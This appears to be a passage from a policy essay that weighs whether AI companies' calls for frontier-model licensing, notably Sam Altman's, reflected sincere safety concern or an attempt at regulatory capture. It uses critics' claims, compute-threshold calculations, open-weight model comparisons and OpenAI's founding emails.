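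LeCun's prediction about power was close to Howard's, but his claim about intent was less consistent. In the interview, he also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could develop AI safely. Companies that believe this are arrogant, but they are not using safety as a disguise. His list of culprits was also too broad, since Google had spent June arguing against a "Department of AI" and Hassabis had just suggested starting with a scientific panel. Hassabis called for a standards body with real influence later, in July 2026, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

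LeCun worked for the company with the most to lose from restrictions on open weights. On November 1 he wrote that he did not object to regulating products, only to regulating research and development, particularly with "arbitrary limits on computation levels". That approach would have left Meta free to publish its models, though governments could still have regulated the products it built with them. By December both camps were lobbying hard for rules that would favor them, according to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023).

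Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he said that misinformation and bias were already a problem, that criminals might misuse the technology, and that in the longer term people might fail to control AI as capable as themselves. He did not want to begin the discussion "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". These concerns explain why someone might sincerely want rules early, but they do not show whether Google would also profit from those rules.

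Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, attacked licensing at about the same time. He told The Australian Financial Review that licensing AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He also said that some large companies, which he did not name, were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source.

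He was more careful in writing. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he granted that some people who spread such fears are sincere. But he thought that large companies wanted licensing or burdensome reporting rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them, that nonprofits raised money by warning of catastrophe, and that individuals gained fame and speaking fees. He described incentives, as Andreessen did, but offered no document or witness as evidence.

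Ng tried to support the charge by arguing that the danger was tiny. For AI to wipe out humanity, he reasoned, a leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved doing so (less than 1 chance in 1,000), other systems would have to fail to stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to acquire the means (less than 1 in 100). Ng called these numbers hypothetical. Multiplied together, they give a risk of at most 1 in 10 million over a century, which would raise the question of what else could explain the alarm. But someone who put each step at 1 in 10 would get 1 in 1,000. Ng also wrote, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people tend to overestimate very unlikely disasters, and that even some AI scientists do so. The AI scientists who run companies may do so too, in which case their alarm could be sincere.

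His own proposal was to regulate applications, with stricter duties for those that reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would have to disclose far more than one with 100. This would put the heaviest burden on companies like OpenAI and almost none on a newcomer, so it deals well with the problem of fixed costs. It would do much less to reduce the risk that someone uses a model with few users to make a weapon.

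Ng had interests of his own, which he partly disclosed. In a November letter, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023), he noted that his venture firm, AI Fund, had invested in a company that worked with him on a course. The same letter weakens his theory, because he had found that few senior American officials believed in the risk of extinction from AI and that the subject tended to make them roll their eyes. They worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to slow open source to keep it from America's adversaries. If Ng was right, warning of extinction would have been a poor way to lobby Washington, and some opponents of open models there were not trying to protect an AI company.

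Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known reply. He wrote on October 31 that Ng was calling the risk of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy", and that this did not fit with Hinton's having left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the fear was invented to win support for licensing, since Hinton gave up a job at one of the companies that would supposedly benefit. But Ng had accused companies, not every worried scientist. LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. On that view Hinton was one of Andreessen's Baptists, and his honesty did not show that Altman was honest too.

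### The suspicion that the companies did not want the law

The critics so far assumed that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass a licensing law. Another cynical reading is that OpenAI asked for regulation to gain goodwill. A chief executive who asks for regulation earns lawmakers' trust and is likely to be consulted on whatever they write. Asking for rules on future models also draws attention away from the product he is selling, including its mistakes and the copyrighted material it may have learned from. Unlike a company trying to exclude rivals, a company seeking goodwill does not need the law to pass and may do best if it never does.

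The hearing partly fits this reading. Durbin was impressed that companies had come to ask for regulation, and Altman told Hirono that licensing was not meant for existing models. Crombie and Nicastro, who themselves think Altman wanted to keep competitors out, report in Econlib that he also met senators privately and had dinner with House members. But Altman himself raised the danger that chatbots would manipulate voters in the next election, which he had little reason to do if he wanted to distract senators from the present.

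Before the British summit, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which itself sold AI models, called talk of catastrophe a distraction from "risks that are much more tangible and immediate", such as misinformation. His claim was about the effect of such talk, and someone can accept it without suspecting a plot. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, did see a strategy. It argued that the companies had persuaded the government to follow their expertise, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow duties proposed in a California bill.

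Wei and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on what policy experts thought companies wanted. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews, 13 with American experts and four with Europeans, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewers promised anonymity, asked what the industry's policy goals were, and showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy.

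Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers did not yet have successful products to protect. Another, an economist, thought a regulatory barrier made little difference to a company facing "billion-dollar training runs". Among the industry's methods, the experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting includes publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for any law. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

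These results are evidence against the accusation in its usual form, but they are weaker evidence than the numbers alone would indicate. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random. They invited nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI, so no interviewee could give an insider's account of what such a company wanted. Experts who never mentioned competition may not have rejected it as a motive. The interviews took place eight months after Altman's testimony, when Congress had passed no licensing law and the industry's attention had moved on. Wei also held a fellowship at RAND, whose head had called for a licensing regime. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser's own interests, citing Andreessen, Delangue and LeCun among their examples.

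*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how the language of safety can hold off binding rules. For example, a company promises to add certain safeguards if a test finds a dangerous ability in its model, and stresses how rigorous its tests are to make the promise credible. When a legislature wants to require something similar, the company answers that the science of testing is too young. In a 2023 filing, OpenAI called methods for evaluating risk "nascent", and a year later Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both statements help keep the rules voluntary, which leaves each company to judge whether it has kept its promise.

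Yew and Judge apply the same criticism to open models. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exempt open-source software from its AI law, citing its importance to innovation, and the final law contains an exemption. A coalition that includes Meta and IBM asked California for something similar. Companies can use openness to argue for exemptions that benefit them, much as they may use safety to argue for self-interested rules.

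Their analysis shows how such language can work, but not why a company uses it. They say they are not arguing that the safety techniques fail. The science of testing really was immature in 2023, and Amodei had warned the Senate that a regulator without good tests would be a rubber stamp. OpenAI also appears to have used its 2023 filing to propose licenses for the most capable models, which a company that wanted only voluntary rules had no need to do.

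In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) look at influence on a larger scale. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate capture and identified 27 patterns, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is a reasonable source for what companies do in public, but it is poor evidence of whether an executive believes his own warnings.

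### What each motive would lead a company to do

Nobody outside the companies could observe their motives in 2023, so the best way to choose between the explanations is to work out how the companies would behave if each were true.

| Reading | Early statements | Scope of the rules it asks for | Conduct when a real bill appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | It worried about the same dangers, and wanted oversight, before it had a product or a lead to protect | Follows the danger, and covers its own best models even if that is costly | Supports binding rules on itself, or opposes a bill for specific reasons and offers something about as strong |
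| Exclusion | Its interest in licensing begins when rivals get close | Catches close rivals and open weights, and suits what it already does | Supports bills that hurt entrants more, and resists those that bind only the leaders |
| Goodwill | It calls for rules when it faces hearings, scandals or bad press | Is vague or distant, and leaves current products alone | Praises regulation in general, but weakens or delays each binding bill |
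| Mixture | It had real worries early, but its proposals change as its business grows | Covers real dangers, in the form that costs it least | Supports bills close to its own practices and fights the expensive ones |

Mixed motives are the most realistic explanation, because a company contains many people. A think tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some companies may genuinely support regulation and still have their positions taken over, by accident or on purpose, by people with more selfish goals. But mixed motives can explain almost anything after the fact, so this explanation is useful only if it predicts something definite, such as a company becoming less willing to accept rules as they become more expensive for it.

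Some of a company's behavior is weak evidence of its motives. A company might propose exempting small models because they are less dangerous or simply because it wants to look generous, and it might oppose a badly written bill whatever its motive. The most informative case is a bill that places real duties on the largest developers and exempts everyone else. A company that fears catastrophe should want such a bill, or a better one. A company that wants to exclude rivals gains nothing from it, and one that only wants goodwill will try to stop or weaken it. A bill that bans powerful open-weight models but requires little of closed ones would distinguish the two cynical motives, because a company bent on exclusion would lobby hard for it, while one that wanted only goodwill would have little reason to.

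## Would a license have kept competitors out?

Congress never passed a licensing law for frontier models, so nobody can observe which companies one would have excluded. The best substitute is to apply the licensing designs that politicians wrote down to models that developers actually trained. This method is imperfect because developers trained those models without a license in mind, and under a real law some would have stopped just short of the threshold or moved the work abroad. It also tests only the effect of a license, not the intentions behind it.

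### The designs on paper

Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to turning Altman's idea into legislation. They announced their framework on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the text published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models". To hold a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included to limit regulatory capture. The senators called this a licensing regime but also wrote that developers should "register",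 and they did not say when the body could reject an applicant.

The senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a sophisticated model, so their framework would have covered a product OpenAI was already selling. Altman had told them in May that existing models should not need a license. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, even small ones. A ten-person company selling face-matching software would therefore have needed a license, even though a much larger company with a weak chatbot might not have. The framework set no threshold, in arithmetic operations or test scores, for deciding which models were covered.

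President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which the White House published, required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they used more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. They did not need anyone's permission. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because even a small model could help someone design a pathogen. The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

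In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that used Biden's threshold to restrict deployment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a testing program at the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data or weights on request, but they could deploy even after a bad test result, so the bill would not create a license. It would, however, require the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress within about a year.

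As of December 2026, licensing still existed only in bills. An order that Trump signed in June set up a voluntary framework and expressly authorized no mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the voluntary system already worked much like licensing, though no law required it.

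### Which models would have needed a license

Applying a threshold requires estimating how much computation went into training a model. The total is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

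For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. A regulator that multiplied by all 671 billion would overstate the model's training compute 18-fold and conclude that DeepSeek had used more than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

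With the sizes that the developers reported, the formula gives these results for three open-weight models:

- **Llama 2 70B:** 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.
- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.
- **DeepSeek-V3:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists almost the same figures: 8.1 × 10^23, 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^24. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and rates that estimate "likely", one step below its highest grade.

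A capability threshold needs a different measure. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the first version of GPT-4 gets 126. No regulator would use this index unchanged, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be no help to a terrorist, but a score of 126 can serve as a proxy for "about as capable as GPT-4".

| Model | Training compute | Capability score | License at 10^26? | License at GPT-4's compute? | License at GPT-4's capability? |
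|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No | No | Yes |

A license required only above 10^26 operations of training compute would not have excluded any of these developers or required a check of any of their models. GPT-4 used only about a fifth of that amount. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 exceeded it, but both came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump rescinded Biden's order.

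If a license had been required for models trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI and Meta would have needed one, and both could easily have paid for it. DeepSeek would not have needed one, even though DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, because it took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's. Only a threshold based on GPT-4's capability would have included DeepSeek.

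Some of these answers are close calls. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, Llama 3.1 405B would have used slightly less than GPT-4. Llama's three-point lead in capability is also well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V3 is much more clearly below the compute threshold. It would be above the threshold only if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 were more than six times too high.

### How the thresholds age

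A fixed capability threshold covers smaller and smaller companies over time, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. In March 2025, two years after GPT-4, Google published the weights of Gemma 3 27B. By Epoch's figures, Gemma scored 131, five points above GPT-4, and took 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a ninth as many as GPT-4.

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would provide about 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that price, the training compute would cost $29 million for GPT-4, $4.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $3.2 million for Gemma. The assumed price seems about right, since DeepSeek put the rental cost of its final training run at roughly $5.6 million. A law requiring a license for any model as capable as GPT-4 would therefore have affected a handful of rich companies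 in 2023, but two years later the same law would have affected any competent team with a few million dollars.

A compute threshold also gets cheaper to reach, but more slowly, because better algorithms don't reduce the number of operations needed to reach it. At the same prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million. If computing became 30 percent cheaper each year, the same run would cost $68 million two years later, still far more than most startups could afford.

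A fixed compute threshold can miss the strongest models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one sixty-fifth of the figure for GPT-4.5, which had come out eleven months earlier. Yet Kimi scored 148, while GPT-4.5 scored 138 and Grok 3 scored 139. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have inspected the two weaker models and ignored the stronger one. This is partly because newer models reason at length before they answer, and a training threshold does not count the computing power they use to do so.

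Altman told the senators that the threshold would need to be revised. Biden's order left revisions to the Commerce Department. Under the 2025 bill, a new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, so an outdated threshold could easily remain in force for years.

OpenAI's proposal of June 2023 avoids this problem because its threshold would rise whenever a more capable model proved safe. Its effect on competitors would have depended on how quickly an agency judged models safe. Epoch found that from January through May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. If the agency cleared each leading model on the day of its release, a developer four months behind would never need a license. If clearance took a year, that developer would need a license for every new model, even one no better than what its competitors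 were already selling.

### The bill and the wait

There is no reliable figure for what the proposed license would have cost, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a licensed developer spends $5 million on lawyers, safety tests, security and audits for each model, whatever its size, and has no other expense except the training run.

| Developer (assumed) | Training run | License | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of total spending |
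|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company above the threshold | $100 million | Required | $5 million | About 5% |
| Small company above the threshold | $5 million | Required | $5 million | 50% |
| Small company below the threshold | $5 million | Not required | $0 | 0% |

Critics of licensing worried that a small company would have to spend half its budget on lawyers and testers. That could happen under a capability threshold set at GPT-4's level, which would cover a model like DeepSeek-V3. It could hardly happen under a training threshold of 10^26 operations, because any company that reaches it has already spent more than $100 million on computing. The choice of threshold therefore matters more to a small company than the size of the fee.

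Fifty percent is also an unusually bad case, because it leaves out spending on experiments and failed attempts. With that spending at the upper end of Cottier and colleagues' estimate, a small company whose final run cost $5 million would have spent $20 million on computing, and compliance would take 20 percent of its total. But reporting incidents and running a risk program would cost money every year, and a company with one product can't spread that cost over several.

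Waiting for approval could easily cost a startup more than complying. A startup might spend $2 million a month on staff and offices and have nothing to sell until an agency approves its first model. A six-month review would cost it $12 million, more than twice the assumed cost of compliance, and a 60-day review would cost it $4 million. Neither the two senators nor OpenAI proposed a deadline for the decision.

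Altman's license would also have covered development, so a company might have had to wait both before and after training. A startup that had reserved 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $14.4 million if they sat idle for a month.

A review that delays every developer equally doesn't change how far the leaders are ahead, so it hurts newcomers mainly by costing them money. The lead grows only if some applications take longer than others. Open-weight models would probably face a long review, since an agency can't withdraw one after publication.

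### Open weights above the threshold

The cost of a license for Llama 3.1 405B would have mattered much less to Meta than whether it could still publish the weights, and the 2023 framework is ambiguous on this. A developer can test a model before publishing it and collect reports of incidents afterward, although it can't see what people do with their copies. Meta might have qualified if the license required only testing and incident reporting.

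Another part of the same framework looks much harder to satisfy. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to use export controls and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A company that puts its weights on a public website can't block users in those countries the way a company selling access to a closed model can. If Congress had applied such controls to every licensed model, it would in practice have banned American open-weight models above the threshold.

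The 2025 bill is friendlier to publication in one respect, because it counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, so a developer could publish a model once it had joined the testing program. But the bill also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for commercial use as a developer with the same duties, and it does not define "substantially". Suppose a five-person startup downloads such a model, retrains it to read medical records and sells the result. Even if it spent very little on computing, it might have to join the program or face fines of $1 million a day. An exemption for small training runs would do little for this startup, because whether the law applies depends on the size of the original developer's run.

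Biden's order was more tentative. It said that published weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards, and it told the Commerce Department to gather opinions on the subject.

An American license would also have restricted American developers more than foreign ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot would not have needed one to train a model in China. The United States could have forbidden American cloud companies to host their models, but it could not have removed the weights from the internet. A strict rule on open weights might therefore have stopped Meta from releasing open-weight models while leaving OpenAI to compete with free models from China.

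### Open-weight models in late 2026

By December 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not steadily closed, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024.

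Other measurements give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch's four-month average counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher outright. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in skills used in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 2026 and reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture. Britain's AI safety institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

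Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that companies keep internal, so the true frontier is probably further ahead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open models have caught up on capability and price, but Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades.

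Neither the license nor the exemption that Altman promised to developers below the threshold became law, so the exemption cannot explain the success of open-weight models. In Mozilla's account, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" as recently as the summer of 2026.

If a license had been required above a fixed capability threshold, the exemption for models below it would have helped competitors less each year. In July 2023 it would have covered Llama 2, then among the best open-weight models, which scored 13 points below GPT-4. A year later Llama 3.1 405B had roughly caught up with GPT-4, and by 2026 the leading open-weight models were far beyond it. If the senators' example had been the threshold, every serious open-weight competitor would now need a license.

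A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably still exempt most of them. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about a tenth of that to train. Raschka's page lists Amazon's Ergo as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. By the formula, Ergo would reach 10^26 only if Amazon had trained it on about 300 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The formula omits reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes, so the true total is higher, but perhaps still below the threshold.

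Altman preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in such abilities, as they do in hacking, they would have needed a license within about half a year of the first closed model to need one. The exemption would still have covered hobbyists and startups with small models, who were never much of a threat to OpenAI's sales, but it would have ended for the few developers, such as Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose free models were good enough to take customers from OpenAI.

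## Did the advocates favor regulation before it could profit them?

The timing of the advocates' statements may help show why they asked for licensing, which cannot be inferred from a license's effect on competitors. If Altman invented a fear of AI to protect ChatGPT, there should be no sign of that fear from before he had a company to protect.

### A call for regulation in 2015

Altman wrote two blog posts about the danger of superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups. OpenAI did not launch until that December. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

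Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, then asked the American government, and all others, to regulate the development of such systems. The post came out in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), a headline that accused him of nothing worse than following a fashion. He had several measures in mind:

- Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a superhuman system or getting help from one. Companies working on such systems would periodically show regulators what they could do, but could keep their methods secret.
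- Beyond "a certain checkpoint", the law could require developers to work on computers cut off from all networks, to have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman system would have to follow built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, and it would watch for other such systems without acting against them.
- Groups that complied would get plenty of research funding, especially if they worked on safety.

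Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules, and he doubted that the other safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

He did not mention a license, and none of his measures would have let a regulator refuse permission. Otherwise, the plan looks a lot like the one he took to the Senate eight years later. The checkpoint serves the same purpose as the 2023 threshold, and the outside code reviews resemble the audits he described to Kennedy. He also wrote that the government would need a new agency because the technology industry no longer trusted the government. That makes it much less likely that he endorsed an agency at the hearing only to please the senators.

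Altman believed in some kind of oversight long before he asked for licensing. But the 2015 plan did not include the power to refuse a permit, the part of the 2023 plan that would have been most useful against a rival. He later stopped supporting that power. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged Congress to reject mandatory approvals before release.

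The post is vague about whom the rules should restrain. Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The bad guys presumably included anyone who used AI to attack financial markets or air traffic control, as he feared some might, but he did not say who the good guys were. By the end of the year he had helped to found an AI laboratory, which he probably counted among them. He also pointed out that the government can classify knowledge that a private company has developed, as it had done with SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Classification would restrict open-weight developers even more than licensing, since it forbids publication altogether.

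One of Altman's views changed in a direction that suited OpenAI. In 2015 he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would make American companies lose their enormous head start. In 2023 he warned Senator Welch that an agency might slow them down enough for China to move ahead. Chinese AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, which may be why his view changed.

Altman's posts are strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leaders invented the danger after ChatGPT succeeded. They are moderate evidence that he sincerely wanted oversight, because he publicly asked for it when he had no AI company to protect. They are much weaker evidence against mixed motives, since someone can sincerely support regulation for years before it benefits them.

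### The emails to Musk

Less than three months after the second post, Altman wrote to Elon Musk about starting a laboratory. Musk co-founded OpenAI with him and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI, and sued Altman. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI released.

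On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation."

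The wish to beat a competitor dates from OpenAI's beginnings, and Altman expressed it in the same short email as his support for regulation. In 2015, however, Google was the incumbent and Altman's laboratory would be the entrant. A rule that made developers show regulators their most capable systems would have affected Google first, since it already owned DeepMind. A wish to slow down the leader could explain Altman's support for regulation in 2015, and a wish to protect his own lead could explain it in 2023, but neither motive explains both. His support continued after he went from challenger to leader, which is modest evidence that it did not depend on his position.

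On June 24 Altman also discussed the timing of a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently been planning. He wrote that the right plan was to wait until the laboratory was under way and then release the letter with a message that he had "been thinking a lot about what sort of constraints the world needs". He offered to leave Musk's name off it and expected more people to support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge, listing the trial exhibits, took Altman to mean that the laboratory would write a letter calling for AI regulation.

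He wanted to have a laboratory before he publicly proposed how to regulate them, which may look suspicious because having one would have given him more influence over the rules. He may also have thought, reasonably, that people would take the letter more seriously from someone who was building AI. His opinion had already been public on his blog since March. The email shows that he thought tactically about when to call for regulation, but it doesn't show that he wanted regulation for tactical reasons.

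In November Altman suggested something closer to a license, though a private one. OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and employees' contracts would mention the rule. Altman thus proposed prior permission for his own laboratory eight years before he proposed it for others. The board was to consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board, so he would have given up little control.

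Altman's promise to support "all regulation" is weaker evidence than the blog post, which he wrote for anyone to read and criticize. Private emails are often more honest than testimony, but Altman had an obvious reason to sound worried and willing to accept regulation in his emails to Musk. Musk was afraid of AI, particularly DeepMind's, and was rich enough to pay for the laboratory. That November he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

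The founders were less candid about openness. OpenAI presented itself as an organization that would spread AI as widely as possible, and in December 2015 Altman wrote in a draft launch statement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk that publishing everything might be dangerous. In a reply to the other founders, which Musk answered with "Yup", Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes".

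This exchange supports two readings of OpenAI's motives. The founders expected to keep dangerous research secret years before they had anything to sell, which makes the safety argument against publishing weights look sincere. But they also kept using openness to attract researchers while privately expecting to abandon it. Brockman was more frank that March in a draft answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, which said that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. By 2023 Sutskever was calling competition the more pressing reason for secrecy. The safety belief from 2016 had become useful to the business, which fits mixed motives better than pure sincerity or pure calculation.

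### The nonprofit and its charter

In 2015 Altman saw that OpenAI's researchers would have a conflict of interest if they profited from the AI they built. He proposed paying them partly in Y Combinator shares, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build".

OpenAI operated solely as a nonprofit for only a few years. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's victory over top players of the video game Dota 2 in 2017 had convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power and far more money to pay for it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). They discussed a for-profit subsidiary that summer but could not agree because Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control. After he left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved a subsidiary that could sell equity to investors.

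OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, said that safety and security concerns would probably lead the company to publish less of its research. OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter did not ask for licensing or any other law. The promise is weak evidence of sincerity, since a company that cared only about winning would not normally promise to give up. But it required nothing of OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help.

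The charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If its leaders believed this, they had a safety reason to want OpenAI to win, and could have supported a rule that kept others out without being greedy or dishonest. A secret memo about market share may be the wrong evidence for critics to look for, since the people who wrote the rule could have seen it as a safety measure throughout.

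### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

When Senator Kennedy asked Altman in 2023 whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy told him, "You need a lawyer." AIChief's *Sam Altman*, which retells a TechCrunch report, notes that three years later Altman was in a federal courtroom in Oakland with several lawyers.

Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked Altman there about a stake in OpenAI that Altman held through a Y Combinator fund. Altman agreed that he had this indirect interest and had not mentioned it to the Senate. He said people generally understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

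Altman's answer in 2023 was accurate if "equity" meant shares in his own name, but it left the impression that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said on its website that the stake came from a small investment the fund made before Altman worked there full-time. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly denied having a direct stake. He also told the jury that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and had given early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that".

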